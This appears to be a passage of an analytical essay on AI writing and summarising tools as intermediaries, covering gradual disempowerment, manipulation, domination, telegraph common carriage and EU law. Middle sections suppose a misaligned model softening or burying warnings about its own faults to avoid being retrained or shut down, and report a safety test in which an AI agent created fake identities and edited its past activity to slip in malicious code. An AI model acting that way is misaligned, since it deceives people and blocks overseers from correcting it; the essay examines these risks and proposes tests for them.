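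A shared taste like this wouldn't cancel out across different companies' products. Hiring may be an exception. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applications may systematically prefer résumés written by the same model, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026).

Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for an AI writing tool to avoid being passed over by an AI reader. If Gmail's ranking also favoured AI-written text, the email the tenant wrote herself might appear lower in her landlord's inbox than one her neighbour had polished with AI. But the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier to choose between products, papers and films. They did not test an inbox, where the software can use more information than the text alone.

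### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others. If AI did most of the work in a country, the government would get most of its revenue from AI companies and have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares this to states that rely on oil money and so depend less on their taxpayers. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If they also ran the tools people use to discuss politics, voters may be slower to demand limits on them.

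Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If the government supports everyone with money from taxes on AI, people depend on a government that no longer needs their work. If it regulates how AI influences culture, it gains power over how citizens talk to one another. All this can happen without anyone planning it, because each company or government only has to do what helps it compete.

People still have a lot of economic power, however. According to the paper, about 60% of the United States' national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. While figures like these hold, workers can strike and customers can leave, even if AI has edited every email they send. An AI intermediary could make organising harder, but it couldn't by itself take away people's value as workers and customers. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI replacing human labour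 on a scale it hasn't yet reached.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also have feedback that counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating off in a warm room. People form opinions about what a technology is doing to them, and some organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI in 2023. Psychologists also find that people who feel something is restricting their freedom often resist to get it back.

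LinkedIn's retreat from AI rewriting is a small example of this feedback, but its members were objecting to a style they could see. People are less likely to resist a change they don't notice, and most users of the biased writing assistants didn't notice.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to make the loss "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so some societies may adopt AI more slowly or contain its effects better. Apple's launch fits this view, since the company held Siri AI back in China and on European phones.

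Kulveit and colleagues' paper contains a partial reply. They expect companies and countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't, so one country's caution might not protect it for long. Jedlička's own examples are mixed. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they often have before.

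Another reply is that people resisting the AI have to communicate through it. A protest movement that organises by email relies partly on the technology it opposes if AI ranks and summarises those emails. The experiments on suggested messages show that such tools can affect which groups people join, but there is no evidence that the tools have weakened a real movement, and organisers can still meet in person.

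Jedlička makes a good case against treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. His case is weaker against treating it as a warning, because Kulveit and colleagues claim only that it could happen and think people can still prevent it. He also doesn't specify when resistance would be strong enough to change the outcome, and without knowing that, we can't say how likely disempowerment is.

### A misaligned AI in the channel

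Suppose an engineer at an electricity company discovers that an AI system has been recording safety inspections that never took place. She drafts a warning email with a writing tool. Her manager's software ranks and summarises the email, and later summarises the thread in which her colleagues discuss what to do.

If a misaligned model handled these messages, it might have a reason to interfere, because people who discover a fault in an AI system may retrain it or switch it off. Without inventing anything, it could change "Stop using this system today" to "we may want to review this system", or keep the email below twenty others until after the weekend. It could also write in a summary that "the team broadly supports further monitoring" when two of the five people wanted to shut the system down.

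Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue in *Artificial Influence* that if machines held most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to match whatever the machines had an incentive to promote. They add that companies have a commercial reason to stop their models from stating obvious falsehoods, but not necessarily ones that users are unlikely to catch. Interfering with a warning could take less skill than persuasion, because it only has to keep people from acting together in time.

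The argument needs all of these premises:

1. People correct mistakes mainly by warning one another and agreeing on what to do.
2. AI intermediaries handle the messages in which they do this.
3. Small changes to those messages can prevent the correction.
4. An AI in the channel has an aim that the correction threatens, and interferes to protect it.
5. Many copies of the AI act alike, and nobody notices.

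The claim about correction is mostly true. Even laws and markets, which Burtell and Woodside list among the ways people control one another, rely on people telling each other what went wrong. But people would notice some failures without being told, such as a blackout caused by the skipped inspections, so warnings matter most when the damage is slow or hidden.

The number of serious warnings that go through AI tools is unknown. Figures on writing requests to ChatGPT don't count warnings separately. People also tend to phone or talk in person when something is urgent, though that is harder when colleagues work in different countries.

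### How little interference would be enough?

Small changes can have large effects when people wait for each other before acting. Jedlička cites work on how many others must act before a person will, including a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Suppose one of ten engineers will object on her own, another will object once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up objecting if everyone can see the objections, but if a summary omits the first one, the other nine stay silent. The same sensitivity also helps the engineers, since a single conversation over lunch could restart the chain.

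Sending several warnings helps too, unless they all fail for the same reason. Suppose each warning passes through three AI tools, and its urgency has an 80% chance of surviving each one. The urgency then has about a 51% chance of surviving all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If five engineers write separately and the failures are independent, the chance that every warning loses its urgency is under 3%. But if the same model handles all five warnings and treats them identically, the chance of losing them all stays at about 49%, however many people write.

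Today's models don't appear to weaken opinions in general. Liu and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues found that, if anything, the models make people sound firmer. This could cause a different problem, because if every email about a minor fault sounds certain and urgent, the manager may not notice the one that really is.

### The agent and the maintainer

In July 2026, an AI tried to manipulate people without being told to. This happened during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The AI was an agent, which means it could take a long series of actions towards a goal instead of just returning text. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, it was running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

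The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created fake online identities. One claimed to have checked the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account, which describes the fake identities as a way of putting pressure on the maintainer.

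This was an attempt to fake agreement, which is close to the behaviour that the argument about warnings depends on. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but it had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that commercial products have. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* reports that AISI acknowledged its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. The agent also seems to have been pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody had approved, rather than pursuing a hidden aim of its own.

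The incident is good evidence that a capable agent can turn to deception when this helps it finish a task, but not that the writing tools in Gmail or on the iPhone do anything similar. The Mythos agent worked for 34.5 hours and could open accounts and contact strangers, while a tool that polishes an email normally receives one draft, returns one text and stops. An assistant that managed someone's whole inbox for months and could send messages by itself would have more opportunity to interfere than an email-polishing tool, though it would still need an aim that interfering served.

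### Could many copies act alike unnoticed?

Copies of a model can behave similarly without communicating, because they contain the same numbers and respond to similar text in similar ways. The models' shared preference for AI prose is a tendency of this kind, and it doesn't require a common plan. But the behaviour of copies also varies. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic counted nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. If that is right, about four in five runs didn't do this. If copies interfered with warnings that inconsistently, many warnings would get through.

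If a misaligned model softened every warning, users who compared their drafts with the results might notice, and auditors could find the pattern with the paired tests that researchers already use to look for political bias. Changes to only the few messages that threatened the model would be much harder to find, but it would have to recognise those messages, often from a single draft, and different copies would have to make the same choice.

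Developers can test for this by planting thousands of invented warnings, some about faults in the model itself and some about faults in an ordinary machine, and checking whether the model softens or delays the warnings about itself more. The invented warnings would have to be convincing, because a model that could tell them from real ones might pass the test and still interfere later.

The engineer doesn't have to wait for the results. She can write the warning herself, then phone her manager and ask how he understood it.

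## Is such power objectionable even if it is never used?

Suppose the tenant's assistant softens every complaint she writes to her landlord. She types "Fix the boiler by Friday or I'm taking it off the rent", and it returns "I'd be grateful if you could look at the boiler when you have a moment." She prefers the new version and sends it. The same thing happens when she writes about the damp in March and the broken lock in June. She approved every email, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her.

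Philosophers give several explanations of what might still be wrong. The assistant may be influencing a user without her knowing why, its operator may have too much power over what she says, or her words may no longer follow from her own reasons. These complaints are easy to confuse, but they lead to different verdicts and remedies.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion and coercion are both open. Persuasion gives someone reasons or incentives to weigh, and a person robbed at gunpoint knows why she is handing over her purse. A manipulated person doesn't understand what is influencing her, so she can't weigh it or resist it.

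Their example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him openly and the choice remains his. If they know he worries about his weight and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, they have manipulated him, even if he then makes the decision he thinks is better. So an assistant could manipulate the tenant even if soft emails got her boiler fixed sooner.

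The tenant can read everything in her email, but she may not know why it was softened. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, whose purpose smokers can roughly guess. If people learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated by the same pictures. The tenant probably assumes that her assistant softens complaints because polite emails work better. If the operator is actually softening them to please property managers who buy its software, it is manipulating her.

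Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and the tenant's obvious weakness is her dread of a quarrel with the man who controls her home. *Online Manipulation* treats only hiddenness as strictly necessary for manipulation, whereas *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, includes exploiting weaknesses in the definition. Targeting makes things worse. Susser and colleagues don't count Uber's messages urging drivers to keep working as manipulative, because drivers can see what the messages are for. But they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. An assistant that softened the tenant's emails most in the weeks before her lease came up for renewal would be doing much the same.

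The definition also requires someone to intend the hidden influence. If the assistant softens complaints only because raters liked polite emails, nobody has manipulated the tenant, although she sends the same words and waits just as long for her boiler as she would if the softening were deliberate. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it was. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging practices that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, without having to prove what happened in each case. That helps when an operator conceals its purpose, but the definition still doesn't cover softening that nobody intended.

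They also hold that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like anything else. But in experiments on biased autocomplete, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect, which casts doubt on this view. Telling users that the assistant softens complaints might satisfy the definition without weakening the assistant's influence.

### The kindly master

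Suppose the operator has never softened a message. It passes on the tenant's threat about the rent word for word, but it could start softening her emails tomorrow by adding a line to the system prompt. Nobody is influencing her, so nobody is manipulating her. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still see a possible loss of freedom. He defends a "republican" idea of freedom, which comes from ancient Rome. In this tradition, a slave with a kind master is unfree because he does as he likes only as long as the master lets him.

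Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes a person facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. She can walk through whichever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper allows it.

According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent, which can be a company, has to know that it has this power, but the person doesn't have to know. Domination is most serious when it affects the choices people need to flourish in their society, which Pettit says include communicating with others.

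An operator could easily misrepresent an option to the tenant, for instance by dropping her deadline and labelling the result "same message, friendlier".

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that if unused power counts as domination, nobody can escape it, since any group of people might band together against them. Pettit replies that an existing agent's power to interfere is different from the possibility that such an agent will come into being. The tenant's operator exists and knows it can change her emails, so it already has power over her. A conspiracy of all the world's email companies is only a possibility, and she should worry about it only to the extent that it is likely.

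Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person. He considers unequal power less objectionable when people can readily escape it, and he thinks a company can't rank above a person. On his view, the tenant has little complaint against the operator, because she can close the app and write the email herself. But her landlord is a person, and Kolodny holds that showing fear or gratitude towards someone powerful can help make a relationship one of subordination. An assistant that adds "so sorry to bother you" to every complaint might express such fear or gratitude on her behalf.

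Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, though the example of the slave suggests something more absolute. The degree depends partly on how long the power lasts, how much harm it can do and how much its holder would lose by using it. He also accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, can be enough to restrain the powerful. Fear of bad publicity could restrain an operator, though less reliably when it handles private email.

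So the tenant has a real complaint about the company's unused power over her emails, but a modest one while she can easily write without the assistant. The complaint becomes more serious if her employer or letting agency makes her use the assistant. Even a modest complaint may justify some public oversight when millions of people have it against the same company.

### Whose reasons the email follows

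Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning. It doesn't require constant reflection. In Susser and colleagues' account of autonomy, it is enough that people can usually give a rough answer they endorse when asked why they did something. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to write his own lectures, even if a talented graduate student could write better ones, so that they reflect his own analysis.

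One could therefore ask the tenant why her email includes "when you have a moment". If she answers that her landlord becomes stubborn when people threaten him, the phrase follows from her reasons, even though a machine wrote it. If she can only say that it sounded nicer, the phrase has little to do with her wish for a working boiler by Friday. After months of asking mildly, she might come to believe that the repairs were never urgent. The experiments with biased assistants make this plausible, though nobody has shown it for ordinary rewriting tools.

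This complaint applies even if the softening is an accident, just as gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Susser and colleagues would probably disagree. They think accidental influences don't usually undermine people's sense that their decisions are their own, because everyone expects some causes of their behaviour to be outside their awareness. That seems right about the effect of rain on someone's mood, but less so about a tool that pushes the same person the same way in every email. Radsch similarly argues that mental autonomy erodes gradually, through defaults and options that feel convenient.

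However, it is unclear how much of a message has to be a person's own. People copy letters from templates, and few could explain why they write "Dear" to someone they dislike.

### Everyone's words come from somewhere

Good manners also soften complaints, and the tenant learned hers from other people. If other people shape all communication, why single out the assistant? Susser and colleagues answer that online manipulation targets particular individuals and has easily identified beneficiaries, unlike social pressures such as telling girls that they are better suited to non-technical careers. This is a reason to object to an assistant that secretly serves property managers, but not to one that softens everyone's complaints equally and benefits nobody in particular.

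Good manners shape what people say, but nobody can rewrite them overnight. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a central authority that decides what language a community speaks, monitors how people use it and can send everyone an updated version. Telling this authority not to interfere would be pointless, because any language it chose would encourage some ways of communicating and discourage others. Lazar thinks digital platforms are in roughly this position. Someone or something always shapes what people say, but a company that does so deliberately, and can change its approach at will, is answerable for how it does so.

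A better objection is that help with writing can make people more autonomous. Suppose the tenant is writing in her third language, and her drafts sound much ruder than she intends. The assistant brings her email closer to what she means. Pettit's theory supports this objection, because he holds that a person who is incapable of taking an option isn't a candidate for being free to take it. He thinks society should try to make up for such gaps in health, resources or information.

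The same tenant would find it hard to manage without the assistant, or to notice when it changes her meaning. The operator therefore has more power over her than over a fluent writer. The people who gain most from such a tool may also most need someone to monitor its operator.

### What her approval settles

The tenant is an adult who read each email before she sent it, and it would be condescending to give her approval no weight. But she approved individual emails, not a policy of softening all her complaints. She would have to compare a year of drafts with what she sent to discover that there was such a policy. People can also approve a text without approving of everything in it. Röttger and colleagues found that writers accepted distortions they said they disliked.

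Pettit doesn't think that welcoming a constraint removes it. He borrows Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom were only getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. But Pettit doesn't count something as a constraint if the person controls it, so it matters who set the policy. If the tenant told the assistant to soften her complaints, and can check that it does only that and stop it when she likes, the policy is hers. If the operator chose the policy, it remains the operator's even if she likes the results.

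She also can't approve on other people's behalf. If every tenant's assistant writes "when you have a moment", landlords may start to treat all broken boilers as minor, and a tenant who writes her own blunt email will seem unusually hostile.

### What the company owes to everyone

Lazar's theory of communicative justice deals with effects like these, which no individual can approve or refuse. It covers public communication, so it would apply to a public online forum where the tenant and her neighbours discuss their building, but not to her private email.

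Lazar argues that freedom of expression is too narrow a standard for such places. The forum could let all the tenants post whatever they liked and still determine, through its design and ranking, whose posts people read. Communication requires attention as well as expression, and attention is scarce. He treats how attention is shared among people of equal standing as a question of justice.

In his view, people have an interest in being listened to and taken seriously as equals, and they rely on communication to learn things and act together. They also have a collective interest in what he calls civic robustness, which depends on a vocal public that can draw attention to what powerful people do and criticise it. Suppose 40 tenants are furious about the same boiler, and the forum's assistant softens all their posts, with each tenant approving their own. Each may conclude that the others are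 only mildly annoyed, and they may never organise a joint complaint.

Lazar proposes three tests for this kind of power: whether it serves the right ends, follows the right procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Keeping neighbours civil is a reasonable end, but a company could pursue it through unpublished rules, and nobody chose that company to decide how angry tenants may sound. Lazar thinks platforms need some role because only they can put such rules into practice, but that doesn't settle whether they should have the final say.

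It also matters whom the assistant works for. Kapoor, Lazar and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who moves between both. If one company's AI softens the tenant's email and then summarises it for her landlord, it is a go-between, though each may think of it as their own helper.

### What each account would require

The table applies the three accounts to different versions of the tenant's case.

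| Version | Manipulation | Domination | Loss of epistemic autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator secretly softens complaints to please landlords | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Softening is an accident of training | No | Yes, if the operator could redirect it at will | If she can't say why she wants it |
| Operator announces the softening and its true purpose | No | Yes, if the operator can still change it at will | If she can't say why she wants it |
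| Operator could soften complaints but never does | No | Yes, unless something restrains it | No |
| Tenant sets the rule, and can check and cancel it | No | Little or none | No |

Disclosure is the natural remedy for manipulation, but it would have to cover why messages are softened as well as the use of AI. Susser and colleagues doubt that people can protect themselves through notices alone, because people often don't know how companies use data to influence them.

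An operator's good intentions don't prevent domination, just as a kindly master's don't, so the operator has to be accountable to someone outside the company who can discover and stop interference. For example, an auditor could have access to the system prompts, and a court could impose penalties. Pettit warns that a state strong enough to protect people from domination could also dominate them. A ministry that approved the wording of tenants' complaints, for instance, would become another intermediary with control over what tenants could say.

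To protect her epistemic autonomy, the tenant needs to be able to contest what the assistant does. It could show her draft beside the rewrite, point out that the deadline is missing from the rewrite, and ask whether she meant to drop it. Every few months, it could also show her how its changes add up.

Any of these remedies can succeed while another problem remains. An operator that announces its softening can still change the policy tomorrow. An auditor could find nothing wrong with an assistant whose suggestions the tenant accepts without thinking. Seeing the changes is probably the most helpful remedy for a fluent writer, since it works whether or not anyone intended the softening, as long as she reads them. The tenant writing in her third language needs the auditor more, because she may not be able to judge the changes even when she sees them.

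## Could a duty of neutrality, like the telegraph's, apply to AI?

One way to restrain an operator is common carriage, a duty to serve anyone who pays, on equal terms, without choosing among customers or messages. American telegraph companies came under this duty slowly, after one of them had carried most of the country's telegrams for decades.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals in 1866, which left it with the only truly national network. It was also closely allied with the Associated Press, a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news. The Associated Press got favourable rates, and in return it sent its reports by Western Union rather than competing lines. A rival news agency therefore struggled to send its reports across the country at a price newspapers would pay.

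The presidential election of 1876 is the usual example of what such an alliance could do. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote. According to HarpWeek, Daniel Sickles, a Republican and former general, checked the returns at party headquarters around midnight. He realised that Rutherford Hayes would win by one electoral vote if he lost no more Northern states and carried Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. Republicans sent urgent telegrams to those three states, and men with bags of money followed within hours, according to American Heritage. State boards then threw out enough votes to give Hayes majorities, though his margin in Florida was only 45 votes.

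Critics accused the Associated Press of slanting its news towards Hayes. This is well supported, because William Henry Smith, who ran its western branch, was a close friend of Hayes and worked for his election, and their letters survive. There is weaker evidence for the more serious charge, that Western Union let Republicans read Democrats' telegrams while the result was in dispute. Western Union kept copies of telegrams, Congress demanded them, and some later leaked to the press, revealing that Democrats had also tried to buy the state boards. The leak shows that the company's files could be used against a party, but not that its managers handed them over during the count.

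A duty to carry everyone's telegrams would have changed little of this, since Western Union already carried both parties' messages. Equal rates might have helped more, by giving newspapers a second source of national news, and strict secrecy might have too.

### How the duty arrived, and where it stopped

New York required telegraph companies to transmit messages impartially as early as 1848, but let them make special arrangements with newspapers. In 1872, California declared every business that carried messages for the public a common carrier, "excepting only telegraphic messages". The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, passed 34 years after the disputed 1876 election, treated interstate telegraph and telephone companies as common carriers and required reasonable rates. They could still charge different prices for different classes of message, such as night telegrams and press reports.

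The telephone had by then become a separate business. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011) traces the split to an 1879 contract in which Western Union and Bell divided the telegraph and telephone markets. In 1934 Congress moved both industries to a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later treated most blocking of phone calls as unlawful.

The FCC never settled on the same treatment for the internet. Net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike, took effect in 2015. The FCC repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down, holding that broadband is an "information service", which Congress had left outside carrier regulation. The court was interpreting a statute, so Congress could still impose the duty. California has its own net neutrality law.

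The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws might cover. The majority also said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expression, and that a state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

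The majority left more room for rules about private messages, because passing on a direct message may involve less editorial choice than arranging a feed. It also said the lower courts should have considered other functions, such as Gmail's filtering. Justice Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that if a platform's owners leave a language model to decide which posts are hateful, it is less clear that any person with a right to free speech made the choice.

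A rewriting tool doesn't fit either category well. The operator's model supplies the words, which looks like expression. But the tenant sends them under her own name, so the operator would have trouble claiming that her email about the boiler is its own speech.

### Republican mail and Gmail's spam filter

The closest modern dispute is over spam filters. In March 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University published a study of campaign emails from the 2020 election. They had signed up to candidates' mailing lists with more than a hundred accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8% of Democratic ones, and Republicans seized on these figures. The researchers found that different services' filters favoured different parties.

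Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Google was making illegal contributions to Democrats. The commission rejected the complaint in January 2023, noting that the study had no findings on why Gmail's filter treated the parties differently, according to *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, partly under California's law of 1872. It alleged that Google diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The case never reached a trial on whether the filter was biased. In January 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), upheld the dismissal of the case. The ruling does not bind later cases. The judges called email "an imperfect fit" for the law of carriers and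 passengers. They reasoned that even if Google were a carrier, filtering is a service it provides to Gmail's users, and the RNC was not a Gmail user.

The last point would matter for AI. If the tenant uses Gmail's own tool to write her email, she is plainly Google's customer. If she writes from another service and Gmail summarises her message for her landlord, she is in the RNC's position, because the summary affects her interests but Google provides it for him.

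TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that supported Google in the case, raised the more basic objection that Gmail resembles a secretary sorting letters more than a stagecoach carrying them, and that people choose it largely because it sorts well. The brief points out that in 2018 the FCC declined to make text messaging a common carrier service, fearing that senders of mass texts would challenge every attempt to block spam. It also argues that a service that blocks too much will lose customers. This argument is less convincing, because people can't easily tell that an email is missing if they never knew about it.

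The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned Google's parent company that spam filtering with partisan effects might break consumer protection law. Spam experts attributed the filtering to how the emails were sent. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, sent mail in a more spam-like way than its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. One sign was that the number of WinRed emails reaching spam traps, which are addresses kept to catch unsolicited mail, rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July. The head of SURBL, a blocklist of suspect domains, said he saw the same pattern in his data.

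A newer study suggests that an outside list of this kind did much of the filtering. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) reports that researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama estimated that filtering cost Republicans $117 million in donations during two periods in 2025. Delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's list that September. Google disputes the method, and even The Blaze, a conservative outlet, concedes that the study doesn't establish political bias as the cause. If the researchers are right, a supplier's technical list may have had a large partisan effect without anyone at Google choosing that effect.

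Google has since created a separate programme for political senders, due to begin on 8 September 2026. Campaigns must register their domains and keep the share of their messages that users mark as spam below 0.3%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes the programme as an easier way past the spam filter, but Cocito's *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (2026), a guide from a campaign software company, says it does not bypass the filter. A Republican spokesman welcomed the change, while a Democratic strategist called it a "VIP lane" and suspected that Google had given in to political pressure.

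The programme has the same terms for both parties, but it isn't common carriage, because a tenants' association that writes to its members in bulk can't use it unless it qualifies as a political committee. The dispute also shows a danger of neutrality duties, since the people who enforce them have political interests too. Nothing proves that Ferguson's letter led to Google's later changes, but an official who can threaten a company over its filter has some influence on whose mail gets through.

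### What would neutral rewriting mean?

American communications law defines telecommunications as transmission "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". A telegraph clerk's job was to send the customer's words unchanged. An AI rewriting tool is made to change them, so it falls outside the definition.

The duty to serve everyone, one part of common carriage, would still transfer to AI fairly easily. A legislature could forbid operators from refusing to polish a lawful campaign letter because of the campaign's politics. Regulators could check compliance by submitting matching requests for opposing campaigns. But a tool that accepted every letter could weaken some of them.

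To prevent that, the law could require the tool to be faithful to the sender. The tool could change the tone and grammar as asked, but not the sender's position, deadlines, sums of money or threats unless she agreed. It could make the tenant's email more polite, but it would have to keep her deadline and her threat about the rent, or ask her before changing them.

The telegraph is a useful but discouraging precedent, because duties of equal service didn't guarantee accuracy. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool merchant, telegraphed his agent in a private code in which "bay" meant "I have bought". The word arrived as "buy", so the agent bought wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. The Supreme Court decided in 1894 that Western Union owed him only the price of the telegram. He hadn't paid extra for a repeated message, which the receiving office would have sent back for comparison, and the company's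 terms put most of the risk on the customer. AI operators could write similar terms, but this kind of check is now almost free, since a tool can show its changes before the user presses send.

A fidelity duty would also keep companies from losing users to less faithful rivals. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that a company that reduced distortion on its own might lose users, but a legal duty would require every company to reduce it.

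A duty to carry messages faithfully does little to settle how they should be ranked, since an unaltered email may still sit below twenty others. The obvious standard for ranking is equal treatment of viewpoints, but this can mean the same rule for everyone or the same results for each side. Suppose a filter blocks every campaign whose spam rate exceeds 0.3%, and 300 of one party's 1,000 campaigns exceed it, against 50 of the other's 1,000. The filter applies one rule to everyone but blocks six times as many campaigns from one side. Goldman goes further in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), arguing that all spam filters are "biased" because their purpose is to select.

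The better test is whether a filter treats similar messages alike. In a paired test, an auditor could send two fundraising emails that differ only in the party named. This would catch a filter that reacts to politics, but it would not require equal results for senders who behave differently.

A duty of equal treatment is not enough by itself when AI rewrites what people say. A model that turns every mild opinion into a strong one treats both sides alike but misrepresents nearly everyone. Equal treatment is also the version of neutrality most exposed to the objection in *Moody*, because someone in government would have to decide which viewpoints deserve it. A duty to preserve whatever the user wrote avoids that decision.

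### A proposal for assistant neutrality

A different approach leaves the assistants alone and makes it easy to choose between them. Anita Srinivasan, a law student, proposes four obligations under the name "assistant neutrality". Phone and browser makers could not sign contracts tying the assistant button to a single company, and users could easily switch it to another assistant. Assistants would disclose the sources behind their answers. Rivals could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Independent overseers would publish a few figures, such as the share of answers that include their sources.

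Srinivasan presents this as the least restrictive option, and it avoids the worst problem with viewpoint rules because no official has to judge whether an answer is balanced. She would base it on the FTC's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Congress would not have to pass a new law, but the duty would be left to the FTC, which wrote to Google about Republican mail.

The proposal concerns assistants that answer questions from the web, and most of it is poorly suited to private messages. The source of a rewritten email is the user's own draft, so naming it gives her no new information. Naming sources works better for summaries, where each point could link to the message it came from. The landlord could then check the basis for "the tenant is unhappy about the heating". None of the published figures would measure bias. An assistant could be easy to replace and cite every source,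 yet still push drafts towards one side of an issue.

Switching assistants also helps little on topics where the models lean the same way. And the tenant can't switch the assistant that summarises her email, because her landlord chooses it.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws seem more relevant to the problem. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that neither clearly prohibits the biases they measured.

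Tsirtsis and colleagues give a different reason for each provision. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document its testing, but it's unclear whether this includes testing for slant in edited text. Providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that a biased rewrite qualifies. Systems *intended* to influence votes count as high-risk, but a button that improves posts has no such stated purpose, and a company that secretly had that aim would be unlikely to disclose it.

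The duty to disclose AI-written text is narrow as well. It covers text published to inform people on matters of public interest, and it lapses if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A separate rule requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated text, though the mark would not show in which direction a tool had shifted the user's meaning. The rule exempts tools for standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. An operator that relies on the second exemption is in effect claiming that its tool preserves meaning, and researchers can test that claim.

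Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of the AI Act as not yet in force is out of date. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the first rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

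"Systemic risk" could arguably also be read more broadly than they read it. The act's definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, if it can spread at scale. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and describes it as a *strategic* distortion of beliefs or behaviour. If an operator deliberately slanted millions of messages, that could plausibly fit the description, but a slant that nobody chose would be much harder to include.

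The DSA's test is somewhat more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their negative effects on civic discourse and elections, among other risks. The rule covers X, including its "Explain this post" button, and LinkedIn. Tsirtsis and colleagues think researchers would first have to show that biased AI text causes such effects, and they doubt that the EU will enforce the law firmly against American companies. It has done so at least once, in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

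The two laws give outsiders several kinds of access:

| Power | Who uses it | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, and access to the model for testing | Reaches the model, not people's drafts |
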